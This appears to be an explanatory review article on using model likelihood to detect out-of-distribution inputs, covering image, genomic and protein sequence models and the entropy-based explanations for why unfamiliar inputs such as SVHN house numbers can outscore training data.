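# Likelihood as an out-of-distribution signal in autoregressive and sequence models, and when it misleads

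## How can a model's own likelihood be used to spot unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It is needed because a neural network produces an output for any input of the right shape, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that output can be both confident and wrong. One group of methods uses the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that a model assigns to the whole input. Many models already compute it. A low likelihood can suggest that an input is unfamiliar. For example, a model of English newspaper text should give a page of Finnish a very low probability. In some experiments, however, unfamiliar inputs have received higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

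### From next-element prediction to a score

An autoregressive model treats its input as a sequence and predicts each element from the ones before it. The elements may be tokens (words or fragments of words), the pixels of an image in a fixed order, or samples of a sound. At every step the model outputs a probability for each possible next element, and one can then look up the probability it gave to the element that actually came. The chain rule of probability combines these one-step numbers into a probability for the whole sequence x of length T:

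p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The rule is exact and holds for any distribution. Its practical value, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao explain in *Machine Learning* (2025), is that it turns one distribution over many dimensions into a string of one-dimensional ones, which neural networks can learn. Since a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to handle, everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

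log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The autoregressive loss is the negative log-likelihood of an input divided by its number of elements. A higher loss means the input is less expected under the model. Training a language model consists largely of reducing this loss on the training data, so the out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the training loss computed on one new input.

If a model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the sentence's probability is their product, 0.1. The negative base-2 logarithms of the three probabilities are 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, which add up to 3.32 bits, or an average loss of 1.11 bits per token. For text, people usually report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 2 to the power 1.107, or 2.15. (With natural logarithms the loss is 0.77, and e to that power again gives 2.15.) This perplexity is equivalent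 to an even choice among 2.15 options at each step.

Dividing by length matters because a total can make long, ordinary text look far stranger than short gibberish. A thousand tokens of plain prose at 1.11 bits each total about 1,110 bits, while ten tokens of gibberish at 12 bits each total only 120. Averaging removes that error but introduces a smaller one, because it dilutes local oddities. Replacing ten tokens of the prose with the ten tokens of gibberish raises the average only from 1.11 to 1.22 bits. For medical images, where the abnormality may fill a small corner of the picture, *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* (2020) therefore sums only the element losses that exceed a cut-off, instead of averaging them all.

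The unit for image models is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each of which takes 8 bits to store raw. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured 3.46 bits per dimension on new photographs from the same collection, or roughly 10,600 bits per image. Even an ordinary photograph therefore has a tiny probability, so a likelihood is informative only when compared with those of other inputs.

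The quantity p(x) is a probability when x is a sequence of tokens, but a density when x is continuous. A density can exceed 1 and gives a probability only when integrated over a region. The literature uses "log-likelihood" in both cases.

### The models that supply the likelihood

Four kinds of autoregressive model are common in work on this score. Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a vector that summarises everything so far. PixelCNN predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels above it and to its left. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, base each prediction directly on the earlier elements, with learned weights, rather than on a running summary. Latent transformers work on learned tokens. An autoencoder (a VQ-VAE or VQ-GAN) compresses a scan or sensor trace into a set of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest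 entry in a learned codebook, and the transformer then models the sequence of entries. Latent transformers provide two scores besides token likelihood, reconstruction error and quantisation error. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies both to arc welding.

Normalising flows and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are also likelihood models, but they do not predict element by element. A normalising flow, such as Glow, maps the input to a simple distribution through a series of invertible transformations and computes an exact density from the result. A VAE encodes the input into a compact code, decodes it, and yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Both have the same ranking problem as PixelCNN, which suggests that the chain rule does not cause it.

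### Bishop's proposal

Density has been used to safeguard neural networks since at least 1994, when Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed engineers' inability to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error, described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues restate the general method, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to make a prediction for any new input whose density falls below a threshold, because the predicting network probably had too few examples in that region to learn anything reliable there.

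This reasoning assumes that a low density under the model means the training data held little like the input, and that a high density means it held plenty. Both assumptions are plausible for a handful of sensor readings and a well-fitted model, but they need an argument when the input has 3,072 pixel values. The method also flags only low densities. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) surveyed earlier work that thresholds a density and knew of none that treated an abnormally high density as suspicious.

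It is easy to see why the proposal appeals all the same. It needs no labels, because a density model learns from the bare inputs. It needs no OOD examples either, which is a real advantage, since nobody can list beforehand everything that might turn up. Compare the detector in *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (2025), a classifier that learns from familiar CT scans together with a small set of representative OOD scans. Such supervised detectors can be stronger where the examples resemble what later arrives, and weaker where they do not, as Duarte and colleagues observe. Finally, where the model in use is itself a likelihood model, as a language model is, the score requires no second network. (Bishop's setting was less fortunate in this respect: a classifier has no density of its own, so the density model comes on top.)

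### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is OOD only relative to a stated training source. For example, the standard benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) uses CIFAR-10 as the training source and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, as OOD data. A separate test swaps the two, so the same photograph of a truck is in-distribution in one test and OOD in the other. *OpenOOD* adds that the application should determine which distribution matters. For image classifiers, it defines an OOD image as one whose class does not occur in training. A likelihood model does not use labels, and may respond to differences in lighting or texture that a classifier's user would consider irrelevant.

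Near-OOD inputs are slightly shifted, such as a head scan with some corruption, while far-OOD inputs are plainly different, such as a scan of another organ. The dividing line varies between papers. In *OpenOOD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) bases the distinction on the degree of covariate shift, which is change in how the inputs look rather than in their classes. For medical tables, *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) counts patients of another age group or sex as near-OOD and a different dataset as far-OOD. Two papers that report results for "near-OOD detection" may therefore be studying quite different problems.

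It is harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD as blurry for such language models. The same problem affects vision. ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs, was once a standard source of unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of its corruptions no longer qualify, because web-scale datasets already contain blurred pictures and compression artefacts, and introduces six new distortions as a replacement. Outsiders can check for overlap between test images and training data only if the training data is open. *OODBench* (2026) checked open models that handle images and text, and estimated with 95% confidence that at least 90% of them had an overlap of no more than 5% with its candidate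 OOD images.

The cleanest remedy is to train a small model on a source one controls. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. The corpus should contain practically no typing errors, so a story with one wrong character in some of its words is OOD for this model by construction, and the share of damaged words sets the size of the shift. They also put typos into exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model pre-trained on a vast corpus. With errors in only 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They treat these questions as OOD too, which is less certain because the web contains so many typos. A drop in accuracy shows that an input is hard for the model, but not that it comes from outside the training source.

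### Thresholds, AUROC and base rates

A detector can flag every input whose loss exceeds a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and its recall, or true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The threshold is usually chosen by scoring in-distribution data that the model has not trained on and setting it so that, say, 5% of the scores exceed it. The data must be held out because a model can overfit. In the extreme case that Duarte and colleagues describe, a sufficiently flexible model puts all its probability on the training examples and none on anything new, however ordinary. A threshold taken from the training examples would then flag every new input.

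This procedure fixes the false positive rate without OOD examples, but leaves recall unknown. Measuring recall requires OOD inputs, and the result holds only for the kinds of OOD input tested.

Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose the score is the loss, and three in-distribution inputs have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, while two OOD inputs have losses of 1.4 and 2.0. The OOD input has the higher loss in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

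A value of 0 is worse than guessing. It means that every OOD input scores as more normal than every familiar one, so the score separates the two groups completely but in the wrong order. Inverting the score would fix that case, but one would have to know in advance to expect this kind of input, and the inverted score would miss whatever the original one catches.

Real figures for head CT scans give a feeling for the scale. *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022) scores scans with a transformer over VQ-GAN tokens:

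| Input | Mean log-likelihood (spread) | AUROC against normal head CT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal head CT | −5803 (256) | – |
| Head CT, flipped left to right | −5850 (253) | 0.55 |
| Head CT, flipped front to back | −7435 (205) | 1.00 |
| Lung CT | −9957 (289) | 1.00 |
| Liver CT | −11116 (658) | 1.00 |

Scans of other organs lie thousands of units away, so any sensible threshold would catch them. The left-right flip lowers the mean by 47 units against a spread of about 250, so the scores of flipped and unflipped scans overlap almost entirely and the detector does little better than chance. This is unsurprising because heads are nearly symmetrical, but it shows that an average over many kinds of OOD input can hide one kind that the score hardly detects.

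AUROC also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are, since neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on how common they are. In use, this rarity strongly affects what share of alarms are correct. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and a detector has 95% recall with a 5% false positive rate, which would be a strong published result. Among 10,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. That share rises to 68% if 10% of inputs are OOD and falls below 2% if 0.1% are. With 1% OOD inputs and the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct.

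## Where has likelihood ranked unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones?

In late 2018, three groups reported that image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, gave higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a collection of street-view house numbers in the same format, than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues and, independently, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, described this failure in October. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, followed in December.

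The same thing happens with a second pair of datasets, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and MNIST contains handwritten digits in the same format. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST tend to give higher likelihoods to the digits than to Fashion-MNIST pictures.

### Models that predict pixel by pixel

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on each of the two training sets. They published histograms of its log-likelihoods rather than averages, and in both cases the histogram for the unfamiliar images is shifted toward higher values than the one for the familiar images.

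Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect with PixelCNN++, a refined version of the same model. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, its AUROC was 0.158, meaning that a random SVHN house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 84% of the time. A threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would also have flagged 98.8% of the photographs.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained their own PixelCNN++ and found an even lower AUROC of 0.095 on the same pair. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, they found an average of 0.089 over ten training runs, with a standard error of 0.002, so an unlucky run does not explain the low score.

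The other test sets give a less uniform picture. Hendrycks and colleagues tried eight of them, and Choi and colleagues ran a similar series with the normalising flow Glow. All the figures below are AUROCs for plain likelihood after training on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | PixelCNN++ (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Glow (Choi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.442 | – |
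| CIFAR-10, mirrored left to right | – | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10, upside down | – | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | – |
| Textures | 0.694 | – |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | – |
| CelebA (faces) | – | 0.756 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.764 | – |
| Computer-generated blobs | 0.932 | – |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | – | 0.938 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood separates Gaussian noise from familiar images without error and does well on downsized ImageNet images. It is mediocre on faces, scenes and textures. SVHN is the only dataset in the table for which the ranking is nearly reversed, with most of its images receiving higher likelihood than familiar ones. The result for CIFAR-100 is close to chance, which is understandable because the two CIFAR datasets are so similar. The flow's likelihood also barely distinguishes upside-down photographs from upright ones, a more serious failure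 because a person would notice the difference at once.

Two-valued noise, in which every colour value is randomly set to either the minimum or the maximum, looks like television static. Its AUROC is slightly below 0.5, even though Gaussian noise is easy to catch. Like simpler images, it contains less information than its raw size suggests, since each value carries only one bit but takes eight to store.

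### Normalising flows, in bits per dimension

Nalisnick and colleagues studied Glow in the most detail, because its structure lends itself to analysis. The table shows their averages (a lower number means a higher likelihood):

| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain mid-grey | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.77 |
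| SVHN | SVHN, held out | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, held out | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain black | 0.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.69 |
| MNIST | MNIST, held out | 1.26 |

The difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, though it looks small in these units. The histograms show the whole SVHN collection shifted towards higher likelihoods, so the difference doesn't come from a few extreme images.

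Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed. They also tracked the likelihoods of both datasets during training to see whether the model had ranked them correctly at first. The curves never cross, so stopping training earlier would not have helped.

The effect also occurs with other training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gives higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. When trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, Glow gives higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The gap is very large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets.

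Results for variational autoencoders are less consistent. Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversed ranking for both pairs. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.423 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, which is closer to chance than to a full reversal. In their decoded images, the clothes came out properly but the digits were barely recognisable. The pixel-by-pixel errors, which make up most of the likelihood estimate, were still about equally large for both datasets.

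### Swapping the training and test sets

The failure disappears when the training dataset and the unfamiliar dataset are swapped. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and that a Glow trained on MNIST gives Fashion-MNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Choi and colleagues' variational autoencoder, when trained on MNIST, separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST with an AUROC of 1.00.

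Together, the two papers show the same pattern for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Glow gives CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood when trained on ImageNet, and also when trained on CIFAR-10, which is why ImageNet is so easy to detect in the first table. For all three pairs, the order is the same whichever dataset the flow was trained on: SVHN scores above CIFAR-10, MNIST above Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 above ImageNet.

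A good AUROC in one direction is weak evidence that likelihood detects unfamiliar images. Someone who tested only a model trained on MNIST would conclude that likelihood is an excellent detector.

Glow encodes SVHN's house numbers at 2.06 bits per dimension when trained on SVHN and 2.39 when trained on CIFAR-10. Training on the matching dataset therefore lowers the figure by 0.33 bits, but under the CIFAR-10 model the two datasets differ by 1.07 bits, about three times as much. Likelihood-ratio methods build on the fact that comparing two models on the same image can reveal the effect of training, which this larger difference hides when two images are compared under one model.

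### Constant images

In tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single shade received the highest likelihoods. Encoding a plain mid-grey image with the CIFAR-10 model takes 0.59 bits per dimension, about a sixth of what a real photograph takes. Researchers had earlier noticed that constant inputs often score highest in generative models. Random noise is at the other extreme, taking almost twice as many bits to encode as storing the image raw would.

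Simple images tend to get high likelihoods, but there are large exceptions. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) scored constant images of many colours with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The log-likelihoods ranged from roughly −20,000 to nearly 0, depending only on the colour. Ordinary photographs fall in between, at about −10,600 bits under Glow, so some constant images score far above them and others far below, although all constant images are equally simple.

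### What later image tests confirmed and limited

Umapathi and colleagues also ran the broadest of these tests. They trained PixelCNN++ models on five greyscale and six colour image collections and compared each collection with several others, including noise and constant images, for 72 comparisons in all. They again found reversed rankings for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Among the colour collections, PixelCNN++ failed most clearly when trained on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN's classroom photographs, as did Glow. Their proposed correction raised the average AUROC by about 57% for the colour collections but only about 14% for the greyscale ones, yet it brought most greyscale comparisons close to a perfect score. Plain likelihood must therefore have been doing fairly well on many of the greyscale pairs.

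They also broke down the likelihood of each pixel. PixelCNN++ predicts a pixel with a set of bell-shaped curves, and the likelihood is high when a curve is narrow and its peak is close to the true value. The model trained on CIFAR-10 makes smaller errors and has narrower curves on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 images. The model trained on images of clothes makes slightly larger errors on MNIST digits than on clothes, but its curves are so much narrower that the digits still get a higher likelihood.

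Ren and colleagues had earlier traced much of this to black backgrounds. Across images, the share of zero-valued pixels correlates at 0.85 with the log-likelihood under the Fashion-MNIST model. Most of a digit image is black, and the model can easily predict another black pixel after a run of them. When the researchers mapped the likelihood pixel by pixel, the background dominated the total for both clothes and digits.

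Umapathi and colleagues dispute the general view that likelihoods from deep generative models are unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They argue that the models learn the large-scale structure of their training images. For example, a model trained on faces gives upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones. But their strong detection results come from a corrected score, so those results support the model more than the plain likelihood.

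Choi and colleagues also tested plain likelihood outside images, on credit-card fraud. They trained a variational autoencoder only on normal transactions and tested it on 492 fraudulent and 492 normal ones. Its AUROC was 0.946, a respectable result for a method trained without any fraud, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on labelled examples of fraud. The transaction records have far fewer values than an image.

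### Bacterial DNA, split by date of discovery

Ren and colleagues extended the question to genomes because unfamiliar inputs are a practical problem there. Laboratories identify the bacteria in a patient's blood from fragments of DNA, and a classifier that knows only certain classes of bacteria may confidently assign an unknown bacterium to one of them. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified, so classifiers would often encounter unknown bacteria.

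Their benchmark imitates this situation by grouping bacterial classes by discovery date. Ten classes known before 2011 supply the training data. The OOD data comes from sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, used to tune a method's settings, and another sixty discovered after 2016, used for the final test. Each input is a genome fragment of 250 letters, which stand for the four bases A, C, G and T.

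Splitting the data by date has two advantages over pairing image collections. It reproduces what a laboratory would have faced at the cutoff, when no examples of the later classes existed. It also yields realistic near-OOD data, because the new and old classes are mixed throughout the same family tree.

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, learned to predict each base from the ones before it. Its likelihood separated new classes from old ones with an AUROC of 0.626. The score points slightly in the right direction, so this is not a reversal, but it is of little practical use. Catching 80% of the fragments from new classes would mean flagging 66% of the fragments from known ones. The confidence of a classifier trained on the ten known classes did little better, with an AUROC of only 0.634. Subtracting a second likelihood from the LSTM's did better than either, so the LSTM had learned more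 than its likelihood alone showed.

GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C, was the main factor obscuring the signal. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and the LSTM assigned higher likelihoods to fragments rich in G and C.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned only that 60% of the training bases are G or C, so it gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T a probability of 0.2 each. A fragment with exactly 60% G and C then has a negative log-likelihood of 1.97 bits per base. A fragment with 70% has only 1.91, so the model rates it as more likely than one that matches the training proportions exactly. Fragments with no A or T have the highest likelihood per base.

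GC-content is a confounder because related bacteria tend to have similar values, whether or not anyone has discovered them. A new bacterium rich in G and C can therefore look familiar without containing any of the patterns that characterise the known classes, and a known bacterium with little G and C can look unfamiliar.

### Protein and genome models since 2025

Recent work on biological sequences mostly studies likelihood for other purposes, but several results are relevant to OOD detection. Many of them concern masked models such as ESM2, which predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. These models do not use the chain rule to compute a sequence's probability, and their "pseudo-perplexity" is only a proxy for the perplexity of an autoregressive model.

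*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) found that a significant proportion of the proteins with the highest likelihoods under ESM2 contained repeated motifs. It suggests that the model finds another copy of the motif elsewhere in the protein and copies the hidden amino acid from it. The likelihood then measures how easy the copying is, and is a poor indicator of whether the protein resembles anything in the training data. Transformer-based models were particularly prone to this.

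A similar effect appears in next-base prediction, where a genomic model assigned higher likelihood to repetitive DNA than to stretches of its own training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested whether low perplexity could identify outputs that reproduce training data. Outputs that matched the training data had a higher median perplexity (1.079) than the rest (1.008). The paper also took the lowest-perplexity output from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data, and 26 failed at least one check for low complexity or excessive repetition. This was not an OOD test, since the model had generated all the sequences itself and real genomes also contain repeats.

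Perplexity also varies between groups of organisms. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for the continued training of protein models, reported much lower perplexity for bacterial proteins than for those of archaea or eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). How common each group was did not explain the differences well. A single perplexity threshold would therefore raise more false alarms for eukaryotic proteins than for bacterial ones, even though both come from the same source.

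Plain likelihood does detect gross nonsense. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the models have a perplexity above 20 on random amino acid sequences, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 20 standard amino acids.

A protein language model's log-likelihood indicates how well the model handles altered sequences, but only up to a point. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) swapped amino acids for one another and tested whether models could still predict which parts of the folded protein touch. The more a sequence's log-likelihood shifted, the fewer of the original predictions survived, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Under random swaps, however, the shift levelled off while the predictions kept getting worse, by another factor of ten. When the swaps stayed within groups of chemically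 similar amino acids, the shift kept growing even though one of the models retained most of its predictions, so the score exaggerated the damage.

### The pattern to be explained

Inputs that receive too high a likelihood are mostly those whose next element is easy to predict, such as digits on a black background, house numbers on a smooth wall, a plain grey square, or a repeating motif. An explanation also has to account for the asymmetry between training sets, the constant images that score badly because of their colour, and the influence of GC-content, which relates more to composition than to smoothness.

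The image models do not generate the images that they rate so highly. Samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 look like rough versions of its photographs, not like house numbers or grey squares. The grey square scores 0.59 bits per dimension, or about 1,800 bits in total, which corresponds to a probability of about 2^-1,800. That is vastly higher than the probability of any typical photograph, but still too low for a grey square to ever turn up in sampling. The genomic model, by contrast, generated the repetitive sequences that it rated so highly.

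## Why can a perfectly fitted likelihood still rank inputs in the wrong order?

A model can exactly match the distribution that produced its training data and still give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihood than familiar ones, so better training does not always correct a reversed ranking. Researchers have explained this in terms of the entropy of the data, typical sets, the coordinates used to describe the data, and the number of dimensions the data fill.

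A generative model describes its own samples perfectly, even if it has learned its training data poorly, so a perfectly fitted likelihood can be tested by using those samples as the in-distribution data. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, compared such samples with OOD images for normalising flows and for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. The samples almost always had lower likelihoods than the OOD images. For example, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gives MNIST digits a higher likelihood than the images of clothes it generates.

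The samples also had lower likelihoods than real images from the training source. A model that matched the source would give both similar likelihoods, so these models did not match it. Reversals can happen without any modelling error, but trained models do have errors, and some researchers consider those the actual cause.

A closer fit can even make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to an image classifier's features for ImageNet photographs, then worsened the fit in steps by moving the mixture's covariance towards a trivial one that leaves out how the features vary together. OOD detection improved at every step.

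### Entropy adds to the loss

Suppose that inputs come from a source q and that a model p scores them. The log-likelihood of an input can be split into two parts:

log p(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x) / p(x)]

Now average over inputs from q. The first part becomes −H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the source. The average of log [q(x) / p(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(q‖p). It is the number of extra bits needed, on average, to encode inputs from q with a code designed for p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same. This gives

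mean log p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

The identity is standard, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used it to explain reversed rankings. For familiar inputs and a perfect model the KL term is zero, so the average negative log-likelihood is simply H(p). The unfamiliar source has the higher average likelihood whenever

KL(q‖p) + H(q) < H(p)

A detector needs only the KL term, which measures how far the new source is from the model. But the entropy of the new source, which doesn't depend on the model, has equal weight in the expected log-likelihood.

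Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a perfect model of it. Heads costs 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, so the average toss costs 0.469 bits. The table shows what other coins cost under the same model, in bits per toss:

| Source | Entropy H(q) | KL(q‖p) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% heads | 1.000 | 0.737 | 1.737 |
| 80% heads | 0.722 | 0.064 | 0.786 |
| 90% heads (training source) | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
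| 95% heads | 0.286 | 0.024 | 0.310 |
| Only heads | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

A source that produces only heads has a third of the real coin's loss, so it always looks more normal than real data. The 80% coin looks suspicious, even though its KL divergence from the real coin is smaller than that of the all-heads source.

The inequality also implies that a perfect model can give an unfamiliar source a lower average loss than the training source only if the unfamiliar source has lower entropy. KL is never negative, so the average loss on the unfamiliar source is at least that source's entropy. This fits the swapped experiments, in which models trained on SVHN or MNIST correctly ranked the more varied CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST as less likely.

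Glow's results in bits per dimension give a rough estimate of the entropy and KL terms. If Glow fitted each dataset perfectly, the entropy would be 3.46 bits for CIFAR-10 and 2.06 for SVHN. The 2.39 bits that the CIFAR-10 model needs for SVHN would then consist of 2.06 bits of entropy and only 0.33 of KL. The KL term would have to exceed 1.40 bits for the model to assign SVHN a lower average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10.

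### Can the KL term be that small?

CIFAR-10 presumably contains no house numbers, so a perfect model would give them a probability of zero. The KL term would then be infinite, and likelihood would detect every house number. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise this objection themselves and conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the two collections are really disjoint, because the slightest Gaussian noise would make them overlap. Even a tiny overlap can reverse the ranking. If a fraction δ of the training source were house numbers, the model would give each of them at least δ times its probability under the SVHN source, so the KL term could be at most log₂(1/δ) bits per image. With the idealised entropies above, the gap between the collections is 1.40 bits for each of 3,072 values, or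 about 4,300 bits. Any δ above 2^-4,300 would therefore be enough. With δ just above that threshold, a perfect model would rank house numbers above photographs but almost never generate a house number, and nobody could check whether the source really contains them at such a rate.

### From averages to single inputs

Even when OOD inputs have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones, most individual OOD inputs may not score higher when each is compared with a random familiar input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem relate the averages to individual comparisons using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Let μ be the mean log-likelihood of OOD inputs minus that of familiar ones, and let σ² be the sum of the two variances. If μ is positive, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with a probability of at least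 1 − σ²/μ².

For 100 tosses of the coin, μ is 31.7 bits and σ is 9.5, so the all-heads sequence has a higher likelihood than a real one at least 91% of the time. The exact figure is 99.997%, because a real sequence can at best tie with it. In this example μ grows in proportion to the number of tosses and σ only with its square root, so the reversal occurs more often as inputs get longer. Short records leave less room for such a gap, which may be one reason reversals are uncommon in tabular data, the question in the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

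### Adding noise to the house numbers

If SVHN's low entropy raises its likelihood, increasing the entropy should lower it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC was low with very weak noise, rose steadily as the noise increased, and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

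They also proved that noise of standard deviation σ on each of d values guarantees a minimum gap between the mean log-likelihoods of familiar and noisy OOD inputs. For a perfect model, and with natural logarithms, the gap is at least

(d/2) × log(e^(2H(q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(p)

This bound grows with σ, but it leaves out the KL term. Noise makes an image both less predictable and less like the clean training photographs, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. However, Kim and Yoon point to earlier work in which turning OOD images into plain ones worsened the reversal, which damage to the content alone would not explain.

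In another experiment they replaced the test image with pure noise before giving it to the flow. They made the noise stronger the less the image resembled the training images, as measured by a separate, pretrained network. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the image. The pretrained network was therefore distinguishing the images, and the flow's likelihood only reflected how strong the noise was.

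### Where low entropy is not enough

Two-valued noise has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per value, far below what a photograph appears to have. The entropy term alone would give the noise a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but PixelCNN++ assigned the two about the same likelihood. The KL term must have offset the difference, roughly two bits per value. The very large differences in likelihood between constant images of different colours come entirely from the KL term, because a source that produces a single image has zero entropy whatever the colour.

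Both the entropy and KL terms are also needed to explain the scores of the bacterial fragments. The toy model assigns a total probability of 60% to G and C. Sources with 70% and 30% G and C both have an entropy of 1.88 bits per base, but only the 70% source scores as more normal than the training source, because its KL term is 0.03 bits, compared with 0.27 bits for the 30% source.

Turning photographs upside down leaves their entropy unchanged, because every picture has exactly one upside-down version. A perfect model would therefore give upright photographs a higher average log-likelihood, by exactly KL(q‖p), where p and q are the distributions of upright and upside-down photographs. Glow hardly separated the two. It may never have learned which way up photographs go, or it may have learned this but the resulting gap is tiny compared with the differences between individual photographs.

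### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, all heads is the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses, but its probability is only about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. Sequences with 84 to 96 heads have a combined probability of 97%, and their negative log-likelihoods are between 0.28 and 0.66 bits per toss. All heads is well below this range, at 0.152 bits per toss against an average of 0.469.

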